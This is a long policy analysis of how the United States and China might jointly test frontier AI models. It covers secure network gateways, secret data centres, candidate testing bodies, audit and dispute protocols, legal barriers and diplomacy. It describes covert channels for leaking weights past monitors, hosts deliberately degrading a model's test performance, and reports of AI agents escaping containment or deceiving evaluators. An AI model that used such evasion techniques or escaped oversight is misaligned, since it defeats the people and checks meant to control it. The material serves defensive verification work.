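A random sample doesn't help the inspector if the host can leave outputs off the list it is drawn from. Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device to prevent this. It would sit on the links between a data centre and the outside world and hash all traffic passing through them. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the host would keep the full data. The inspector could then pick any hash and require the host to take the matching data to a separate, secure facility, where computers would rerun the model and check whether the declared work accounts for the traffic.

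The device also has to stop the host from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. Each packet of data carries technical fields, some of which the sender can fill in freely, so a secret program could use them to send information. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. Each side supplies a number x or y and commits to it before seeing the other's, and the device combines them bit by bit:

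r = x ⊕ y

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If at least one side picks at random, r is random too. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the host cannot send a code in the pauses.

The design does not need any processor that both sides trust. Each side relies on its own components and monitors the other's through optical splitters, simple parts that copy the light in a fibre. The host can use a splitter to confirm that the inspector's hashing device sends only correct hashes. Both delegations could inspect a splitter much more easily than an AI chip.

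Hashes can still reveal short messages. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If the gateway hashed messages that each contained one token and were otherwise predictable, the inspector could hash all 200,000 possibilities and read the text by finding the matching hashes. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

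Storing the records looks affordable. For a cluster of 100,000 chips that sends out each token in its own bulky message, Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 1,260 petabytes of data a year, which would take roughly €22.5 million of hard drives to store. The estimate is deliberately high, and they still put the cost of the drives below 1% of the cost of such a data centre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a separate research note by Cankaya, puts the upfront cost of recording devices at the boundary below 0.01% of the data centre's. Recording traffic between the chips inside would be harder because there is much more of it.

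The remaining leaks are more worrying than the cost. If inspectors tolerate small rounding differences, a host can hide a message in its choice among the tokens that would pass the check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leak in under three days. This assumes a fully busy cluster whose owner controls every output, but it shows why exact reproduction is worth the effort. A host could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the points where answers break off. That would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, too little to leak a model but enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in a few hours.

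The proposal assumes that guards or sensors make sure the gateway is the only way out, and that the inspector knows the data centre exists. These are large assumptions, and Cankaya and colleagues leave both problems to others. The gateway also doesn't directly prevent a secret computation inside the building. It is meant to keep the results from leaving unnoticed, but a result as short as a password might still slip through.

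Nobody has yet shown that the complete device works. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. They point out that other engineers have built the main parts at full speed, and expect a small team to need a few months for a demonstration.

Amodo's pilot tests a similar combination on real hardware, recording a rack's network traffic and checking samples of the work with the method of Karvonen and colleagues. Amodo has not yet reported results. Useful results would include the false alarm rate and how often the system catches attempts to pass off one model as another. Catching a slightly retrained copy would be much more impressive than catching a crude swap.

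Amodo is also working on memory wipes, which could remove a second model hidden in the machine. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on the firm's blog, describes checking a cluster's memory with the same random-number method that inspectors could use on erased drives. The aim is to do this in minutes rather than hours or days, though a small part of the memory may be impossible to wipe. After the wipe, the host could load the committed weights while the inspectors watched. But the host could still bring in another model later unless something else monitored the incoming traffic.

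### Models and sites that nobody declares

A gateway on one data centre reveals nothing about a second data centre that the host has kept secret. Separate bodies of research from Oxford and MIRI deal with this problem at length.

The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about computations in data centres but probably could after a few years of serious work. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. In its main scheme, each state's data centres produce commitments to their data and code. The states also build a neutral data centre together, where programs check the revealed data against the commitments and the rules. Neither side sees the other's data.

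Either chips with secure enclaves or network devices like the gateway could produce the commitments. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two systems that depend on different suppliers. They caution that the cost and difficulty of the network version at full scale remain unclear, and that none of this will happen without political will.

| Task | Estimate | Source |
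|---|---|---|
| Visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Possible almost immediately | MIRI |
| Designing, building and deploying checking devices that sit outside the AI chip | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Verifying rules about data-centre computations | Not today, but possible within five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
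| Adding new checking functions to AI chips | Several years before enough of the new chips are in use | Harack and colleagues |

The estimates for inspections and external devices are the easiest to believe, because both methods use familiar technology. The five-year estimate depends on several systems that nobody has yet run together. It is also a year old, and the "serious effort" it assumes has so far amounted to a few small pilots.

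For undeclared sites, Harack and colleagues rely mainly on methods that need no cooperation, such as satellite images, signs of investment in power supplies and intelligence work. These can show that a state has built a large data centre but seldom what it computes there. MIRI recommends tracking the chips themselves. A chip could help to confirm its own location by answering signals from several servers. If a reply arrives after time t, the chip can be no farther away than

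d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. MIRI warns that an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could let another computer answer in its place.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a MIRI paper that examines 28 possible checks, Scher (2026) calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster with the computing power of eight H100 chips. This view differs less from the Oxford study than it appears to, because Harack and colleagues are most confident about sites that inspectors already know about. Where the two papers agree, they are not fully independent evidence, since Scher also co-wrote the Oxford study.

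Small clusters matter because two ordinary AI servers can hold a model with one trillion parameters. To train a new frontier model in secret, a state would need a far larger site, which satellites or informants might find. But it could copy a model that had already passed the joint test, train it a little further and run it in a basement. Inspectors are therefore least able to rule out an undeclared, modified copy of the declared model.

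To account for secret copies that the host might train further, inspectors can train the model further themselves during the test and measure what it can do afterwards. The result would give some evidence about any secret copies as well as the official version. It would not cover a copy that the host later improved with more data or better methods than the inspectors had.

Finding the copies themselves would depend mostly on people. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect covert projects, and suggests asylum for informants and their families. Rewards could follow the model of American financial regulators, which pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. States could also allow inspections of undeclared sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand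 such inspections, and the inspected state cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Inspectors would also need some idea of where to go, and two servers in a basement would show few signs of their presence.

### Models that anyone can download

Open weights remove most of the difficulties of testing. American experts can download a Chinese open-weight model, compute its hash and test it at home for as long as they like, with full white-box access and tools they would never show to a rival. They don't need to protect the host's weights or trust the host's chips. Anyone can also check whether a company that offers the model is running it. Karvonen and colleagues did this in a small case study, sending questions to several providers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and comparing the answers with those from a trusted copy.

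After the test, a developer that keeps its weights private can still correct a fault, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do this only for its own service, because thousands of people may already have copies that neither the developer nor its government can recall. MIRI points out that no existing defence can stop a determined attacker who has the weights from getting around the model's rules of behaviour. A test of an open-weight model's safeguards is therefore very weak evidence of what a hostile user could do with it.

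Governments could have chips block any file with a dangerous model's hash, but a trivial change to the weights would get around this. Scher discusses the alternative of letting chips run only models on an approved list. This would stop modified copies on chips that enforced the list, but not on unmonitored chips. The chips would also have to prove which model they were running, and someone would have to show that the approved models were safe even after further training. Scher notes that the closest precedent, copy protection on films and software, has a poor record.

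The same model therefore needs a different test if the developer intends to publish its weights. The two states could agree on what a closed model's official service may do and check the service later. With an open model, they would have to assess what anyone might do with the weights after modifying them, and do so before publication, while the developer can still decide to keep the weights secret.

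## Who would operate and audit the tests

An operator has to test a closed model before its developer decides whether to release it. That operator will settle many small questions that no protocol covers, such as whether a crashed run counts or when a technician may enter the weights room. Neither government has an obvious body for the job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test frontier models have little power to act on the results, and the agencies with that power have few people who can run the tests.

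### Five arrangements

The United States and China have not tried any of the arrangements below on a secret model. The table shows how they would probably divide control in each.

| Arrangement | Weights | Test tasks | Keys and logs | Who can stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national testing with shared methods | Developer and its own government's testers | Each state's own, plus a shared set | Each state keeps its own | The state running the test |
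| Host-run site with foreign inspectors | Host | Inspector, until the run begins | Split keys, one log for each side | Either side |
| Site in a third country | Host, as an encrypted copy at the site | Inspector, as an encrypted copy at the site | Split keys, with an extra log for the operator | Either side or the operator |
| Jointly staffed laboratory | The laboratory, on loan from the host | The joint staff | The joint staff | Staff from either state |
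| Remote testing by an independent body | Developer | The independent body | Developer and independent body each keep their own | The body, or the developer by cutting access |

Parallel national testing is the cheapest option. Each government tests its own developers' models by agreed methods and sends the other the results. The two governments could start with open-weight models, which both can download and test, and compare scores. NIST, the US standards institute, already lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. With a closed model, though, each government would have to trust the results the other reported. A government could mislead its rival without forging anything, by sending only the reassuring results.

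At a host-run site, the inspectors bring their own tasks and instruments, and the weights never cross a border. But the host's police and customs officers control who and what gets in. The host could refuse a visa to the inspectors' best engineer, or hold their traffic meter at the airport until it was too late for the test. The delegations could discourage this by agreeing to treat an obstructed test as a refused one, which would leave the model without a pass.

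If the site were in a third country, neither government would control the building. However, the state whose model is being tested would have to send the weights abroad, to machines that a foreign operator could open unobserved. The operator's intelligence service might want the weights, and either superpower could pressure a small state that depends on it for trade. A third country is better suited to storing less valuable things, such as a share of the key to the test logs.

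*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious version of the jointly staffed laboratory. A leading American developer and a leading Chinese one would merge to build the best models in the world. The merged laboratory would make an American and a Chinese version of each model, and the two countries would split the computing power for running them roughly equally. Both states would have the weights, so there would be much less to hide. Goldstein and Salib prefer this to a simple promise to share models because a state could break such a promise by building a better model in secret. But their proposal has a similar weakness, since it works only as long as the joint laboratory stays ahead of any secret national one.

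A joint laboratory that only tested models would be a smaller step. Its permanent staff would still learn one another's methods, and the host's nationals on the staff could tell the developer which tasks to prepare for. If the inspector wrote the tasks alone and kept them from the host's nationals, the two sides would share little besides the building.

Remote testing by an independent body needs the fewest people on site. The body sends its tasks to the model through an ordinary interface or a secure enclave, as in AVERI's trial with Google. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that developers can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. The body also cannot check whether anyone has tampered with the machine if it never visits.

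For a secret model, the host-run site seems the best of the five arrangements. It requires less of the host than moving the weights would, and the inspector can still examine the room. The others could support it, with parallel testing of open-weight models serving as a rehearsal, a third country guarding part of a key, and independent experts checking the scores.

### The American testing centre

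The natural American operator is the Commerce Department's testing centre. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems.

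The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The centre therefore has much of the experience a joint test would need. It also has a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit behind two of the enclave trials.

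The centre has little money, though. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A few audits at the higher levels that Brundage and colleagues describe would use that up. As of May, Congress had also not given the centre permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

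Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

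The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. The Asia Society briefing says that administration officials reportedly ordered a pause in June while agencies implemented a new executive order. The centre still issues guidance, including NIST's recommended practices for incidents during training and evaluation. Critics told the Associated Press that White House control could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others thought this control might bring it more prominence and money. The critics' worry is serious for parallel testing, because China would have to rely on the centre's reports. It matters less at a host-run site, where Chinese inspectors would collect their own evidence and might prefer a counterpart who can get a quick decision from the president's staff.

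### What the June 2026 order allows

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It sets out the present American system of testing models before release, and instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

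The order also directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer also helps choose the partners who will use the model early to strengthen their defences. According to the White House text, none of this authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

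*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a memo from the lobbying firm BGR, traces how the order's 30-day maximum came about. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the EU's code of practice suggests as a minimum for most evaluations. But a developer in a hurry can offer fewer than 30 days.

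*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met their 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The White House still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). So the order is a reliable guide to who has authority, but it doesn't show how the testers work.

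The US government's testing arrangement with developers would be a poor basis for a joint test. Its threshold covers only cyber ability, and the Americans could not show Chinese inspectors a classified benchmark. Developers share their models on condition that the government keeps them confidential, so a foreign delegation would need a separate agreement with the developer.

Another American agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, has more relevant experience with secure testing. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether they could help somebody build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society suggests that such weapons, along with chemical and biological ones, may be the easiest subject for early technical exchanges, because neither state wants third parties to acquire them. That seems right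 for exchanges about testing methods, but the nuclear test questions would be harder to share because they may themselves be among the most closely guarded secrets in either country.

### British, Singaporean and Chinese candidates

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best equipped of the government testers. According to a comparison by the Associated Press, its budget is about $80 million a year, and in 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It built the cyber ranges that GPT-6.2 Astra solved, and it has learned from its own containment failure. But like the American centre, it depends on developers' consent. China would also be unlikely to accept the institute as neutral, because Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners.

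Singapore's institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million. It has less experience with dangerous capabilities than the British institute, although it has tested Google's model with private questions inside an enclave. Singapore has close ties with both China and the United States, which makes its institute a more plausible keeper of a sealed record. Keeping the record would also require fewer experts than running a cyberattack test.

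In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services, has the strongest legal powers. Companies must register public generative AI services with the CAC and submit security assessments, and it can call on technical bodies such as the national computer emergency team. Chinese regulators may also inspect training data and algorithms, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. The CAC can therefore demand information and access that the American centre has to request. However, these duties apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover a secret model that a developer uses only internally.

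In version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, China's national cybersecurity standards committee covers models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. Zhao points out that the framework is guidance and gives independent evaluators no legal right to continuing access.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions unveiled in February 2025, is a network whose members include research centres at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the American and British institutes, the network does not test models itself, but several of its members do. A Chinese inspection team might therefore combine the CAC's authority with the Shanghai laboratory's testers.

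The Shanghai and Beijing laboratories also build models, so an American developer would be letting a potential competitor into the test room. The Beijing academy is also on the United States' Entity List, so sending it American technology requires a licence. A Chinese team without staff from these laboratories might have authority but little idea of what to look for. The host could accept testers from a laboratory on condition that they stay out of model development for a year or two afterwards, but it could not easily enforce this once they were home.

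### Private auditors

The six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

These audits and a joint test would check different things. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that the auditor checks whether a company has put internal controls in place and set up a team to run them. A company could pass the audit and still own a model that can take over a defended network. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who needs no government licence. The Cato Institute sees this as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing,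 and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. A rival state would be more likely to worry that a company could choose a lenient auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait for a period before moving to or from the industry. A separate "auditor of auditors" could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board supervises the accountants who audit listed companies. The researchers also want other ways of paying auditors, so that they depend less on the companies they examine.

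The two rival governments could pay equal shares into a fund and agree on a list of qualified auditors. Each would strike out the names it distrusted, and a random draw would select the team from the rest. An auditor who wanted more work would have to remain acceptable to both governments. This might make auditors reluctant to reach any strong conclusion, so the fund should pay the same fee whatever they find. The list would also need enough qualified people that some remained after both governments had struck out names. If it had ten names and each government could strike out five, together they could remove everyone.

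### What allies have learned from joint tests

Allied institutes have tested models together since 2024. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* describes the American and British test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first joint evaluation by the two governments. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led an exercise for a wider network of institutes. They tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge and several languages, and checked whether it invented facts missing from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

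The American and British institutes got different results in December 2024 when each used its own cyber tasks to test o1, an OpenAI model. On the American tasks, o1 did better than the best model they compared it with, but on the British tasks it did worse. Neither institute had reason to suspect the other of cheating. If an American and a Chinese team had got these results, each might have thought the other had rigged its tests.

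Much of this disagreement can come from simple choices. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of attempts. A team that allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while a team that allows ten and counts any success has a 65% chance of reporting that the model can do it.

In 2025, Singapore and Britain led another exercise, this time on agents, with tasks that covered cyberattacks, fraud and leaks of private information. The joint tests have given the institutes useful practice at writing a common method. But the partners had little reason to deceive one another, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the method would work if one participant wanted a particular answer.

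### An audit, step by step

An audit at a host-run site could have five steps:

1. The two delegations sign a protocol that fixes the claim, the model's hash, the tools, the budget, the number of runs, the scoring rules and the deadline for objections.
2. Both enter their keys to unlock the weights and the tasks.
3. Each side records every run on its own device, and the two compare their records after each run.
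4. Auditors who took no part in the test replay a random sample of runs.
5. Both delegations sign the result, or one of them contests it.

The protocol should also specify when a result expires. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when one of their assumptions stops being true. In a joint test, the signed result could lapse whenever the developer retrains the model or adds tools beyond those in the protocol.

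For the weights and the tasks, it makes sense to require both sides' keys, since neither delegation should be able to start a run alone. The same rule would be risky for the logs. If a log proved that the host had cheated, the host could "lose" its half of the key, and nobody could read the log again. The delegations can prevent this by giving a third share to a neutral keeper and letting any two of the three open the log. They pick a random number a and hide the key K in a straight line:

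f(x) = K + a × x

The host receives f(1), the inspector f(2) and the keeper f(3), where f(x) = K + ax. Two points determine a line, so any two of them can work out K. With K = 5 and a = 3, for example, the shares are 8, 11 and 14. The host and the keeper can calculate from 8 and 14 that the line rises by 3 at each step, so it starts at 5. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about K.

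This puts the host at a disadvantage, because the inspector and the keeper could open the log without its participation. The encrypted log should therefore stay in the safe at the site, where the host can at least see who reads it.

Two logs are useful only if the delegations can compare them quickly. If each recorder chains its hashes, as an enclave can for an agent's commands, matching final hashes mean the logs match. If the final hashes differ, so does every hash from the first mismatched entry onwards. The delegations can find that entry by comparing the hashes halfway through the logs, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. This takes about 20 comparisons for a log of one million entries, and the delegations then need to open only the disputed entry. Each recorder should have its own tap on the cable, or somebody could feed both the same false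 data.

In the replay, the auditors can rescore the saved evidence to check whether the scoring program was wrong. They can also rerun recorded inputs on the committed model, under the original conditions, to check that nobody swapped the model. They can start some runs afresh to see whether the first results were unusually good or bad by chance. All of this has to happen at the site because the weights cannot leave.

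### When the two sides dispute a result

Chemical weapons inspectors have a well-developed procedure for results that a state might reject. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state under inspection may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate. At least two designated laboratories must analyze any sample that inspectors send away. Laboratories earn this designation by passing regular proficiency tests, and both China and the United States have designated laboratories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, also sends the laboratories control samples whose contents it knows, to check for mistakes.

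A dispute in 2018 showed why the controls need good records. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, Russia's foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of another chemical, BZ. The OPCW's director-general replied that the substance was a precursor of BZ and came from a control sample prepared by the OPCW's own laboratory. Russia did not accept the OPCW's wider findings, but the OPCW could answer this claim because it had recorded what it put in each sample.

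Unlike an AI model, the evidence from the runs can be divided into samples that the host could safely send to a laboratory. Two teams of auditors could work in separate rooms at the site, each with a copy of the evidence from all 300 runs. The operator would add some control runs with known outcomes, such as attacks by an open-weight model that everyone agrees succeeded. Both sides should have the hash of the list of controls before scoring begins, so that nobody can later claim that an awkward result was a control.

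If each team independently misjudges a run with probability e, they disagree about it with probability 2e(1 − e) and are both wrong with probability e². If e is 5%, they would disagree on about 28 of the 300 runs, which a third team could decide, and both would be wrong on fewer than one run on average. But a badly written scoring rule could mislead both teams in the same way, and their agreement would hide the mistake. The control runs help catch such mistakes only if they include difficult cases.

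Rescoring cannot settle a dispute about whether the host made the model perform badly. The inspector needs fresh runs for that, and some difference between the two sets is normal. Suppose the model succeeds in 3 of the first 300 runs and 9 of a second 300. If its true success rate has not changed, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, so the difference would not justify an accusation. A split at least as uneven as 3 and 12 would occur only about 3% of the time and would justify an investigation. The delegations should choose the cut-off before the first run, as they should the number of runs.

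The OPCW can also take a dispute to its Executive Council, where 41 states can vote on it. Two rival states that disagree cannot settle the matter by majority vote. If the replay and the third team do not resolve it, the most honest outcome is a signed statement that the test was inconclusive, with each side's account attached, and the model does not pass. An inspector could abuse this by contesting every good result, so the protocol should limit each side's challenges and require it to name the runs it disputes.

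The United States has already refused to follow part of the chemical weapons model. The Senate approved the convention in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected on American soil go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The government would be at least as protective of evidence from a secret AI model, which is another reason to bring the auditors to the site.

### Legal barriers

American export law could stop a joint test before it begins. Under Commerce Department rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Asia Society reports that the department's 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 barred "foreign nationals" from using the model. A Chinese inspector at a test site in Virginia might need a licence to use any model under a similar order.

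Export controls on chips raise similar problems. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. A bill in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to the same paper. Depending on their final wording, such rules might apply to Chinese testers at a site in Singapore, particularly if the testers came from a laboratory that also builds models. A narrow exemption could solve this, similar to the licence exception that American export rules already contain for equipment the OPCW uses in its inspections.

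Chinese law creates the same difficulty for American inspectors. The Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An American inspection team might not count as such a body, but a Chinese developer would be unwise to rely on that. China's espionage and state-secrets laws, which have been tightened since 2023, also cover a wide range of documents and data related to national security. Before an engineer at a Chinese company explained a log to American inspectors, the government would have to approve in writing which records the inspectors could see and which questions the engineer could answer.

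Companies also have to agree. The American government cannot use the June order to make a developer submit a model to American testers, let alone Chinese ones. It could offer the company payment or another benefit, such as a faster export licence. A developer would still want to know who would compensate it for a stolen secret. Congress set a precedent in 1998, when it put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law and allowed companies to seek damages from the US government if international inspectors took their trade secrets.

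Inspectors need protection from arrest. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally. An attack on the mock network would be authorised, but if an agent escaped while working on an inspector's task, the police could question that inspector. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors much of the immunity that diplomats have and largely exempts their papers and approved equipment from searches.

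In a joint AI test, exempting inspectors from searches would violate the rule that nothing leaves the site unchecked. The agreement could instead protect inspectors from arrest and prosecution but let the host search them at the door. If the host found a hidden drive, it could keep the drive and send the inspector home.

None of this would help a hospital whose records an escaped agent had destroyed. The hospital might have to sue a company that blamed a foreign ministry, and the ministry could claim immunity. The host government is better placed to pay the hospital promptly, whoever was at fault, because the machines are on its territory. It could then use the logs to recover the money from the inspector's government if a hidden instruction in one of the inspector's tasks had caused the escape, or from the developer if an employee had left a connection open.

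## Why governments would accept or refuse joint testing

Lawyers could draft the necessary exemptions and immunities if both governments wanted a joint test. So far, Washington and Beijing have publicly agreed only to talk about AI and to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold another official round for more than two years. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, blames a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, is harsher in *How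 Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writing that the Chinese diplomats complained about American export controls on chips. Both accounts are American, and a Chinese participant might remember the meeting differently.

Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, this was not a formal agreement, and neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's.

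Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Beijing presented it as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had issued no similar statement when Asia Society wrote its briefing.

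The September summit in Washington produced the clearest commitments. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House announced the same two things but called the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

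On 10 November, Bessent previewed the next round in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said they should have no illusions about their differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese access to American chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

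Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. In the Chinese account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. He did not mention testing in his remark on AI. Trump told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

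The next day Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Reuters reports that the leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

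| Commitment | Who announced it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments, 2024 | How either side could check it |
| Dialogue on AI | Both governments, 2026 | Its agenda and its regular participants |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September 2026 | What counts as an incident and who answers the call |
| Exchange of practices for testing models before release | Bessent, 10 November 2026 | Which practices, and whether the exchange has begun |
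| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November 2026 | Which decisions, and whether Beijing would confirm it |

Even the incident channel would require domestic changes first, because neither government can warn the other about an incident that its own developers haven't reported. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that no American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides AI supervision among several agencies.

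### What each side could gain

An escaped agent, or a criminal with a capable model, could harm either country regardless of where the model was built. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data, VOA reports. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that an open-source Chinese model helped contain the Hugging Face attack. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising subject for early cooperation.

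This shared exposure is a good argument for exchanging test methods, but a weaker one for joint tests. If Chinese engineers showed American engineers a better way to detect an escaping agent, both countries would be safer, and neither would have to give the other access to a secret model. A joint test offers more than an exchange of methods when one side has to decide whether to believe the other. For example, the Chinese government might want evidence that the safeguards on an American model would stop a criminal from using it against Chinese hospitals.

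A joint test could also reduce each side's fear that the other has secretly pulled ahead. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that leaders with no information about the other side's testing will assume it is neglecting safety in a reckless race. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 40% chance that the best declared American model can carry out a certain attack, and an independent 10% chance that an undeclared one can. The chance that at least one of them can is

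1 − (0.6 × 0.9) = 46%

A completely convincing test that ruled out the declared model would lower this to 10%, but no further, because an American government with a stronger model in reserve would be happy to submit the weaker one.

Better evidence might not reassure people much. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, but many Americans still worry that China has some advantage that benchmarks miss. Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. If so, people might discount another reassuring test result as they have the earlier ones.

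The largest potential benefit of joint testing is that it could support an agreement to slow AI development. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A result from a joint sandbox could be one of those warning signs. For example, both countries could agree to slow down if a model from either one exceeded a set level of skill at cyberattacks.

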